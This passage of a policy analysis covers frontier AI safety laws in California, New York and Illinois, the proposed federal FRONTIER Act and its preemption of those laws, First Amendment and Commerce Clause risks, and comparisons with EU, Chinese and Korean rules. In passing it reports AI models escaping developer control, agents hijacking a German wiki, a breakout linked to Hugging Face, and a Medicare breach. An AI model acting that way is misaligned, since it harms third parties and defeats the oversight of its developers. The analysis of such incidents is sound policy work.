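| Deemed-compliance clause | Conditional | Someone has to decide whether the other government's rule is equivalent |
| Third-party audit | Hard | Qualified, independent auditors are scarce, though accepting the Illinois audit would avoid the problem |
| Rulemaking | Hard | Needs technical staff whom AI companies also want to hire |
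| CalCompute | Hard | Planning costs millions of dollars, and building a cluster can cost hundreds of millions |

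## Can Washington block, replace or adopt the state laws?

Congress could override the laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the president can't do so alone. As of early December 2026, Congress hasn't acted. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would write much of the three state laws into federal law, make several parts stricter, and stop the states from enforcing most of their own versions. Companies could also challenge the state laws in court, where the duty to publish judgments about risk would be the hardest part to defend.

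### How federal law displaces state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. A court can also find preemption where a company can't obey both a federal and a state rule, where the state rule obstructs Congress's goals, or where Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left no room for state law. All of these require a federal statute or a regulation that a statute authorizes. Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI safety, so SB 53 has little federal law to conflict with.

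An executive order, which is an instruction from the president to the executive branch, can't fill that gap. To comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican nationals. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas did not have to obey, because neither a treaty nor Congress had given Bush that power.

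Federal agencies also need authority from Congress to block state laws. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, it also barred states from adopting their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down that ban because Congress had not given the commission authority to impose it.

### Federal attempts to stop the states

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in a budget bill that the House passed in May 2025. The bill would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and systems. Negotiators shortened the period to five years, but the Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. At the time, none of the three governors had signed a frontier AI law.

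The Trump administration then turned to measures that didn't need a vote. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, and that the FCC examine whether those rules interfere with its work, CSIS reports. Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 went further. It directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. It also threatened some of the states' federal broadband money, and asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace state rules. After *Mozilla*, the FCC would first have to find a statute that gives it power over AI developers.

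The funding threat has legal problems too. Congress can attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly, but a president generally can't add conditions that Congress never authorized. A federal appeals court applied that rule in 2018, when Trump tried to withhold grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials. A threat can still influence a state that can't afford a long lawsuit. This one did not stop New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, or Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 the following July.

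In March 2026 the White House sent Congress legislative recommendations, which CSIS describes as a lean outline for a light-touch national law that would preempt existing and future state AI laws. The administration's position shifted slightly after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, in April. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before such models are released, but the order Trump signed in June made participation voluntary. A voluntary program is a poor basis for preemption, because a company can decline the federal request and obey the state law.

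On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that "development" covers whatever a developer does or directs before deployment. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* notes that states could still enforce general laws, common-law remedies and rules on how companies offer or use AI after deployment.

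A document from Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", but the draft's text does not distinguish this from preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The line between development and deployment would also have caused problems. California's reporting rule would probably have been preempted if a model escaped its developer's control during training, but if the same model escaped a month after its release, California could have argued that the rule concerned deployment and still applied.

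### Has anyone sued?

It isn't clear whether anyone has sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison mentions no such case, but it dates from June 2026 and isn't a survey of litigation.

A lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, raises similar questions. The law requires developers to publish summaries of the data they used to train their models. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued. The ruling is mildly encouraging for the states, but it is preliminary, and a summary of training data is more factual than an assessment of catastrophic risk.

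OpenAI and Anthropic supported all three frontier laws and so are unlikely to challenge them. A suit is more likely to come from xAI, a trade group such as NetChoice, or the federal task force. Trump's order suggests that the plaintiff could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce and that some violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak.

### Do the laws burden interstate commerce too much?

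The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

The main modern case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban mainly affected farmers elsewhere. Pork producers said the ban would raise farm costs by about 9 percent. They argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business outside its borders, but the Supreme Court rejected any such general rule.

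The producers also relied on a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). If a law treats in-state and out-of-state companies alike, a court applying that test strikes it down only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The producers lost this argument five to four. Some justices in the majority thought that judges can't weigh animal welfare against farm costs, and others thought that the producers had not shown a large enough burden. Six justices would have kept the balancing test, so a developer could still use it.

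SB 53 should pass this test. It doesn't favor California companies, and more of the leading developers it regulates are in California than anywhere else. Its burden looks small. Even on the highest estimate for New York's stricter original bill, a year of compliance would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue about 0.1 percent of that revenue. The local benefit is a somewhat better chance of preventing or containing a catastrophe. A court can't easily measure that benefit, but it would struggle to call such a small cost clearly excessive.

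SB 53 has one avoidable weakness, the lack of a geographic clause. *Ross* allows a state to regulate what people sell there, even if producers elsewhere must change their methods, but it doesn't clearly allow regulation of a transaction that has no connection with the state. In 2015 the federal appeals court for California struck down part of a California law that required royalties on art sales, because that part applied to sales in other states. A Texas developer with no customers, staff or computers in California could make a similar argument against SB 53. New York's geographic clause avoids the problem, so another state should copy its wording.

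New York's act has a smaller problem of its own because it exempts academic research at accredited New York universities but not at universities elsewhere, which looks like discrimination. This has little practical effect while no university trains frontier models, and a legislature that copies the act could exempt all accredited universities.

California's AB 1 would be much easier to challenge in court. An order to suspend a model's training in a Texas data center, or its release worldwide, could cost the developer billions of dollars and affect customers in every state. In a real emergency, California would have strong reasons for such an order, but a court would still ask why one limited to California wasn't enough. The answer would depend on the danger. If the model could help someone in Nevada make a pathogen, for example, blocking it only in California would do little good.

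### Do the laws compel speech?

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are most tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts about a product or service. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld an Ohio rule that lawyers who advertised "no fee unless you win" must say that losing clients might still owe court costs. A state can require such a disclosure if the information is purely factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

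If a requirement doesn't qualify, the state has to meet a harder test. The hardest is strict scrutiny, and most laws reviewed under it fail. The state must show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way of serving it.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court for California, the Ninth Circuit, make SB 53 less secure than *Zauderer* alone would suggest:

- *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made social media companies report to the state how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about them. The court held that these reports forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably failed. California agreed in a 2025 settlement not to enforce those provisions.
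- *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a law that made online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material, and plan how to reduce the risk. The assessments were confidential, but the court still treated them as compelled speech and held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional.

The law in the second case closely resembles SB 53, which also makes companies assess risks, describe how they reduce them, and send some of the results to the state in confidence. But the judges in both cases were mainly worried about state pressure on companies to suppress lawful speech by their users. A developer that writes about whether its model can help make a nerve agent is describing its own product, and people of any political party would want to prevent that harm. SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk, so companies don't have to define a contested term.

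Climate disclosure may be the closest comparison. One California law requires large companies to publish their greenhouse gas emissions, and another requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused the law on risk reports while it considered an appeal, but let the emissions law go ahead. The court gave no reasons, but the result fits the idea that states can more easily require companies to disclose measurements than judgments.

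The same distinction applies to SB 53. A transparency report has to include facts such as a model's release date and the languages it supports, and an incident report describes what happened and when. A framework is mostly factual too, because it describes the company's own practices, such as having two outside groups test a model for ten working days. The provision most open to challenge is the duty to publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, because a company might have to publish its opinion that a model is unlikely to help an amateur make a virus. An executive who thinks such fears are science fiction could object to having to discuss them at all.

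California could answer that a company writes the assessment under its own framework and may reach any honest conclusion, and that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. These are good arguments, and the duty would probably survive if courts treated the summaries as information about a product. But under strict scrutiny, the state would have to explain why confidential reports to officials wouldn't be enough.

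SB 53's ban on false statements could also go too far in some cases. A state can punish a company for lying to customers, but the ban covers any materially false or misleading statement a developer makes about catastrophic risk from its models. Those statements might include an executive's remarks in a debate over legislation. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements should prevent most such cases.

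### Does copying by more states change the risk?

If more states copied these laws, the two challenges would be affected differently. Under the Commerce Clause, inconsistency between state laws is a greater danger than their number. A developer would have little reason to complain if twenty states adopted SB 53's text, but twenty different audit standards would burden it substantially. A clause accepting another state's reports or audits would therefore help defend a law in court as well as save money.

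Copying a law doesn't change whether the compelled speech in it is constitutional, but it gives challengers more courts to choose from. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so its rulings don't bind courts there. Courts elsewhere have also rejected compelled opinions. In 2006, the federal appeals court for Illinois struck down a state requirement to label video games as sexually explicit, and in 2024 the federal appeals court for Texas blocked a law that made booksellers rate the sexual content of their books. If the Supreme Court rejected a provision that twenty states had copied, none of those states could enforce it.

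The table rates the main provisions. The last column anticipates the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause.

| Provision | Commerce Clause risk | First Amendment risk | Effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Low | Moderate | Overrides it |
| Basic facts about a new model | Low | Low | Overrides it where the facts relate to catastrophic risk |
| Summaries of risk assessments | Low | Highest of the existing duties | Overrides it |
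| Incident reports | Low | Low | Overrides it |
| Ban on false statements | Low | Moderate outside product claims | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection | Low | Low | Probably leaves it in place |
| Third-party audit | Moderate if every state orders its own | Low | Overrides it |
| Registration | Low | Low | Probably overrides it |
| Power to suspend a model (AB 1) | High | Unsettled | Possibly leaves it in place |

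A state can reduce these risks when drafting its law by adding New York's geographic clause, asking for facts and test results instead of general opinions, and including a severability clause so that a court can strike down one duty without ending the others.

### What Congress is borrowing

Obernolte and Trahan announced the FRONTIER Act on 21 July 2026 as a revision of the frontier safety part of their June draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows that the bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July.

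Much of the wording in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes from state laws. It uses California's computing threshold and almost all of the state's definition of catastrophic risk. Its yearly compliance audit closely follows the Illinois act, including the rule that an auditor may have to read documents on the developer's premises. On its registration form, as on New York's, developers list owners of 5 percent or more and three contact people.

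| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act (June draft) | FRONTIER Act (July bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Framework | The company decides its content | The company decides, and a licensed verifier judges whether it is adequate | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
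| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Same | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Need not be reported | Must be reported | Must be reported |
| Deception of the developer | Must be reported, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Need not be reported | Same as SB 53 |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed verifier, every six months | Yearly compliance audit; for the very largest developers, a licensed verifier also judges safety at least every six months |
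| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Same as the June draft |
| State laws | Not applicable | Bars rules on model development for three years | Bars rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |

The FRONTIER Act would fix SB 53's most obvious flaw by treating any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. It would therefore have covered the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had connected the attack to its own tests at noon on Monday, 20 July, its report would have been due by noon on Thursday. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited that week's breakout as a reason for the bill in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's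 office.

Federal penalties would also grow with delay. A company that filed a required report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, while SB 53 appears to cap the penalty for the same failure at $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the similar penalties in the June draft might be weaker than the states', because a state could punish several violations on one day. But when a company conceals something for months, the federal daily penalty would probably matter more.

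Commerce would also have power over safety. A licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. This standard is stricter than anything in the state laws, though a company that expects enormous benefits could use it to justify considerable risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

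The bill is weaker than SB 53 in a few places. Its list of framework topics does not separately include managing the risks of internal use, though developers would still send the government quarterly summaries of those risks. Its bans on false statements are narrower than SB 53's, covering only transparency reports (where the falsehood must be knowing), registration statements, and the reports that the largest developers file after a verifier's assessment. The narrower scope weakens enforcement but makes the bans easier to defend under the First Amendment. Commerce could raise the computing and spending thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the department could not extend the law to cover them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers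 would have no way to report a violation.

Two other proposals appeared in the autumn. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a general duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a license, unlike the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk to a court. Even so, the bill goes further than SB 53, which requires no outside evaluation and gives the state no power to block a model. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker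 than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Congress is borrowing from state laws while trying to replace them. This partly fits what OpenAI calls reverse federalism, but the federal proposals would also add powers that no state has enacted.

### Floor or ceiling?

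A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal minimum wage is a floor, since an employer in a state with a higher minimum has to pay the higher amount. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more. For example, federal law stops states from requiring a stronger warning on cigarette packets. If Congress made SB 53 a federal floor, Illinois could keep its audit requirement, but it would have to drop the requirement if Congress made SB 53 a ceiling.

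The FRONTIER Act would bar states from moving to "adopt or enforce" laws that place "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous. A state might argue that a law it passed before the federal act is not new, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

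The ceiling would leave gaps. Whistleblower protection isn't one of the three subjects, so the protections in California and Illinois would probably survive. They would be less useful, though, because employees could no longer report violations of state duties that no longer applied. State power to suspend a model or limit its computing isn't covered either. Newsweek noted in December that the June draft could conflict with California's new bills. Under the July text, the reporting and evaluation duties in AB 1 would be invalid, but its emergency orders might survive unless a court found that they obstructed the federal system for such orders. Congress probably didn't intend to override a disclosure law while allowing a stricter one.

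The July ceiling is narrower than the June one, which would have stopped almost all state regulation of model development. That change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. But the July ceiling has no expiry date, while the June one would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

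As a third option, Congress could let one state test stricter AI duties and allow other states to copy them. The Clean Air Act does this for new cars. California can ask for federal permission to set stricter rules, and other states may adopt California's standards but not write their own. This gave manufacturers two standards instead of fifty. For AI, Congress would have to choose the state, and the permission would depend on politics, as it has for cars. In 2025 Congress voted to revoke several of California's permissions.

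### The argument for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that frontier models belong to a national market, so one set of rules should cover them. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork". This argument is fairly weak for the three existing laws, because they share most of their text and developers can reuse the same documents. It will get stronger if California passes AB 1 and Massachusetts writes its own rules on testing.

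The national security argument is better. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five major developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to test models before release. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models. No state could do either as effectively. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would also have authorized $100 million a year for the center, while California expected its emergency office to spend only a few million on SB 53.

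But these advantages show only that a federal law is needed, not that it should set a ceiling on state laws. States could continue to receive reports and sue companies over broken promises while federal scientists tested models. A ceiling is easier to justify for powers that could directly conflict. If California ordered a company to switch off a model that the federal government was using to defend against a cyberattack, somebody would need the authority to decide whether the model stayed on.

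### The argument for letting states act

Opponents of preemption point to Congress's record. It has considered many AI bills but passed no frontier safety law, and the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, as Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a ceiling. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Industry and labor groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. CSIS, which wants a national law, considers the states useful test beds and says their experiments should inform Congress.

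The FRONTIER Act's timetable supports the opponents. Its preemption clause would take effect immediately, but most of its duties would start later. If Congress passed the same text next year and the president signed it on 1 March 2027, California would lose the power to enforce SB 53's framework and reporting duties that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to create a channel for incident reports, and developers would have until 1 March 2028 to publish a federal framework. For a year, no government in the United States could fine a company under either law for breaking its published safety plan. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins.

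Enforcement would also depend more on Washington. State Attorneys General could choose to receive the federal reports and sue under the federal act. But a state could not sue if the US Attorney General had already sued over the same violations, and its case would have to wait if the US Attorney General sued later. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and settle it cheaply. A floor would prevent this, because states could still sue under their own laws.

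A ceiling would be a reasonable trade if the federal duties were at least as strict, had already taken effect and left states able to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act does well on the first condition, except on whistleblowers, but fails the second and only partly meets the third. Its sponsors could fix most of these problems with small amendments.

This Congress has very little time left to block, replace or adopt the state laws. Lehane urged it in September to act before it adjourns, and the bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. New York's law and most of the Illinois act will take effect two days earlier, on 1 January. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws. Any bill would still need Trump's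 signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

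## Could other countries use these laws?

Other countries could copy the California, New York and Illinois laws, but most would gain little from copying them whole. Anyone can already read the safety frameworks that developers publish under California's law. A foreign government has a greater need for prompt reports when a model does damage in its territory. The state laws are weak on this point because they rarely require a report before somebody is hurt. The European Union's alternative rules include a wider reporting duty, though they may not cover unreleased models.

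### The European alternative

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its main duties for developers of the most capable models are to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Act gives few details on how to do this; most are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

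These duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' figure. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The EU sets no minimum revenue, so a start-up with a powerful model has these duties too, though the Code allows small companies simpler ways to comply.

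The lower threshold may soon cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the figure or find a better test.

The Code also covers more kinds of harm. Three of its four named risks resemble those on the states' list: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The fourth is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive voters on a large scale. Manipulating an election might not injure anyone or damage property, in which case it would fall outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk.

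Outside evaluators under the EU's Code test what a model can do, whereas Illinois auditors check whether a company kept its promises. Developers should give evaluators enough time, typically at least 20 business days, and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also do so if evaluators are in short supply, but it must have searched for them early, for instance through a public call, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

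| | The three states | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25, and the Commission can designate other models |
| Company size | Most duties start above $500 million in revenue | No revenue threshold |
| Safety plan | Public, with redactions | Goes to the EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary, and only where necessary |
| Outside check | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois | Independent tests of the model, with two exceptions |
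| Power over a model | None | The AI Office can seek its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine is $600 million. The AI Office could not use its enforcement powers until August 2026, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, reports that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Few countries could staff such a system. Even the EU unit in charge had only 36 people when its powers began, according to The Next Web, although the experts who led the drafting had supported a staff of 100.

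### One accident under both systems

Suppose a water company in Portugal uses a frontier model to help run a treatment plant. The developer has $2 billion in revenue and also sells the model in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, the developer learns that the model escaped control at the plant the night before. The operators have since shut it down. The table shows when the first report would be due, depending on what the model did.

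| What the model did | EU Code | New York and Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecked the plant's control system beyond repair, hurting nobody | 3 March | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Broke into a supplier's computers and copied its records | 6 March | No clear duty | No clear duty |
| Changed the chemical dose, and a resident died | 11 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 16 March |
| Changed the chemical dose, and a resident became seriously ill | 16 March | 4 March, 9 a.m. | 16 March |

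The EU would receive reports of all four outcomes, while the states would be certain to receive reports of only two. When someone is hurt, however, New York and Illinois require a faster report than the EU does.

In the first two cases, the duty to report under the state laws would depend on whether the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026) object in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that officials often need a report to find that out, so the law shouldn't make reporting depend on it.

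The EU would also learn more about an incident than the states, which require little more than a date and a short statement. The first report under the Code covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The comparison changes for models still in testing. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was an internal one it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the Act covers the hack (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

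Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI did have to report the hack, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future. OpenAI also signed the Code, whose reporting commitment covers a model's entire life, though the company could reply that a voluntary code can't extend the Act. The AI Office is testing the question with formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews calls the first enforcement test of the rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

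The EU's reporting rules also have gaps for minor incidents. OpenAI filed a report about the German website its agents took over, where they left about 18,000 posts. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report about the RubyGems security incident. The Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be to require a report, and the Code sets no deadline for reporting misbehavior that does no harm.

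A country writing a new law could combine the EU's list of incidents, which includes many without injuries, with the states' coverage of unreleased models. The state laws usually cover an incident only if someone is injured, and the EU rules may exclude unreleased models.

### Did one side copy the other?

CSIS argues that the American and European texts developed together, and doubts that they are an example of the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to other countries. In its account, the first influential document was the Biden executive order behind the states' computing threshold, which EU negotiators also used as a benchmark. Many of the experts, companies and advocacy groups that shaped the state bills also worked on the European rules.

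The wording of the laws supports this account. New York copied whole definitions from California, but the EU uses its own terms, "systemic risk" and "risk tiers", and sets no minimum number of casualties. The EU could not have copied the state laws directly, because the AI Act became law more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53.

Both sides also drew on what companies were already doing. Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026). When legislators asked for a published safety plan, several companies had already written one. This helps explain why the duties are similar even though the wording differs.

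Europe influenced the American debate. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act cited the EU Code in support of their bill. Lehane used the Code to argue against duplication, telling Newsom that its requirements were "similar to many being contemplated in California".

In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) argues that the three state laws are moving American regulation toward something comparable to the EU's AI Act. His detailed comparison, though, is between the Act's product-safety rules for high-risk systems and the June draft of the federal bill. The state laws are much weaker than the Act because no state can take a model off the market.

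### Borrowing outside Europe

Chinese regulators could use the state laws to fill a gap in their own rules. China already requires incident reports. In July 2025, it and the EU were the only jurisdictions to do so for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China also requires companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers 31 risks, mostly related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability.

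Zhang and colleagues recommend that companies also be required to have a frontier safety policy and run tests for dangerous capabilities before they can register. They cite SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code as evidence that governments are converging on such policies, and suggest that China could let developers set their own danger thresholds "in the spirit of SB53". They note that three Chinese companies promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks and have not done so, which is an argument for a legal requirement.

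The result would be stricter than SB 53, because a Chinese regulator could refuse to register the model. This is a proposal by scholars, not Chinese policy. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the paper, now works at California's emergency office, which shows how small this field is.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which resembles SB 53, in December 2024, nine months before Newsom signed California's law. The act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. California might have influenced that choice, but so might Biden's order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000.

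Some other well-known proposals are also too old to have borrowed from SB 53. The British government promised in July 2024 to regulate developers of the most powerful models. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which concerned "high-impact" systems, lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that sorts systems by risk, much as the EU does. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thought in 2025 that the EU Code might shape what the world expects of frontier developers. The EU rules are the more useful starting point for a government that wants powers over models as well as information about them.

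SB 53's whistleblower section is especially relevant to Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where California's protections are unlikely to help employees. Britain's general whistleblowing law covers some safety disclosures, but a section on frontier AI could clarify which ones. Legislators outside the US aren't bound by the First Amendment, so they could require franker judgments about risk than an American state safely can.

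### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries have no frontier developer and only a small share of any developer's customers. New Zealand, for example, produces about 0.2 percent of the world's economic output. If sales followed that share, a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue would sell about $4 million a year there and, at a 50 percent gross margin, earn $2 million in gross profit. A separate audit costing $2 million would use up that profit, and the company might reasonably leave.

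American pressure is another risk. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered discriminatory toward American technology companies. Small countries can gain leverage by acting together, as they do in the EU, where most members have no frontier developer.

A country in this position depends on what developers disclose elsewhere. The state laws help it more than the EU Code does, because frameworks written for California are public, while most of what developers write for the AI Office is not. But the country has no say if California changes its law or Congress overrides it. CSIS notes that voices from the Global South were missing when the current rules took shape.

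Such a country depends most on others to tell it about incidents. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. None of the three state laws requires a developer to tell a foreign government anything, and SB 53 doesn't include foreign officials among those with whom California may share a report. OpenAI, which had no such duty to Australia, took a month to tell it about the Medicare breach.

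### Copy the law or accept its reports?

A small country could accept reports that developers already file elsewhere, much as a deemed-compliance clause accepts compliance with federal rules. If an incident affected people or computers in the country, the developer would send its government a copy of any report filed with New York or the EU. This would cost the developer very little, and the country would not need to write its own reporting form.

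Accepting New York's reports would not have helped Australia, however. Nobody was injured in the Medicare breach, so there was probably no state report to copy. The EU's reports would be more useful because they cover serious cybersecurity breaches, unless the exemption for research models applies. A country that relies on another government's reports won't receive reports of incidents that fall outside that government's definitions.

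It should therefore add one short duty of its own. If a frontier model, released or not, breaks into a computer system in the country or contributes to a death or serious injury there, the developer would have to tell a named national office within 72 hours of finding out. This would have covered the Medicare breach. If complying took each developer 200 hours a year at $200 an hour, it would cost $40,000, or 2 percent of the New Zealand profit in the example. South Korea's law also has a provision worth copying, which requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a local representative.

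For everything else, the country could rely on the frameworks, audits and evaluations that developers produce for larger markets. It should ask for the documents themselves, because a small country's officials would learn nothing about a model or an incident from a company's signature on the EU Code, which Lehane wanted California to accept.

The government could also ask larger authorities to share what they know. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and they recommend using this provision for AI security incidents. They also criticize some state laws for limiting the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments. To get confidential information from the EU, a small country would need secure storage and a law exempting the reports from public-records requests.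 It could start negotiating a confidentiality agreement before its legislature passes any AI law.
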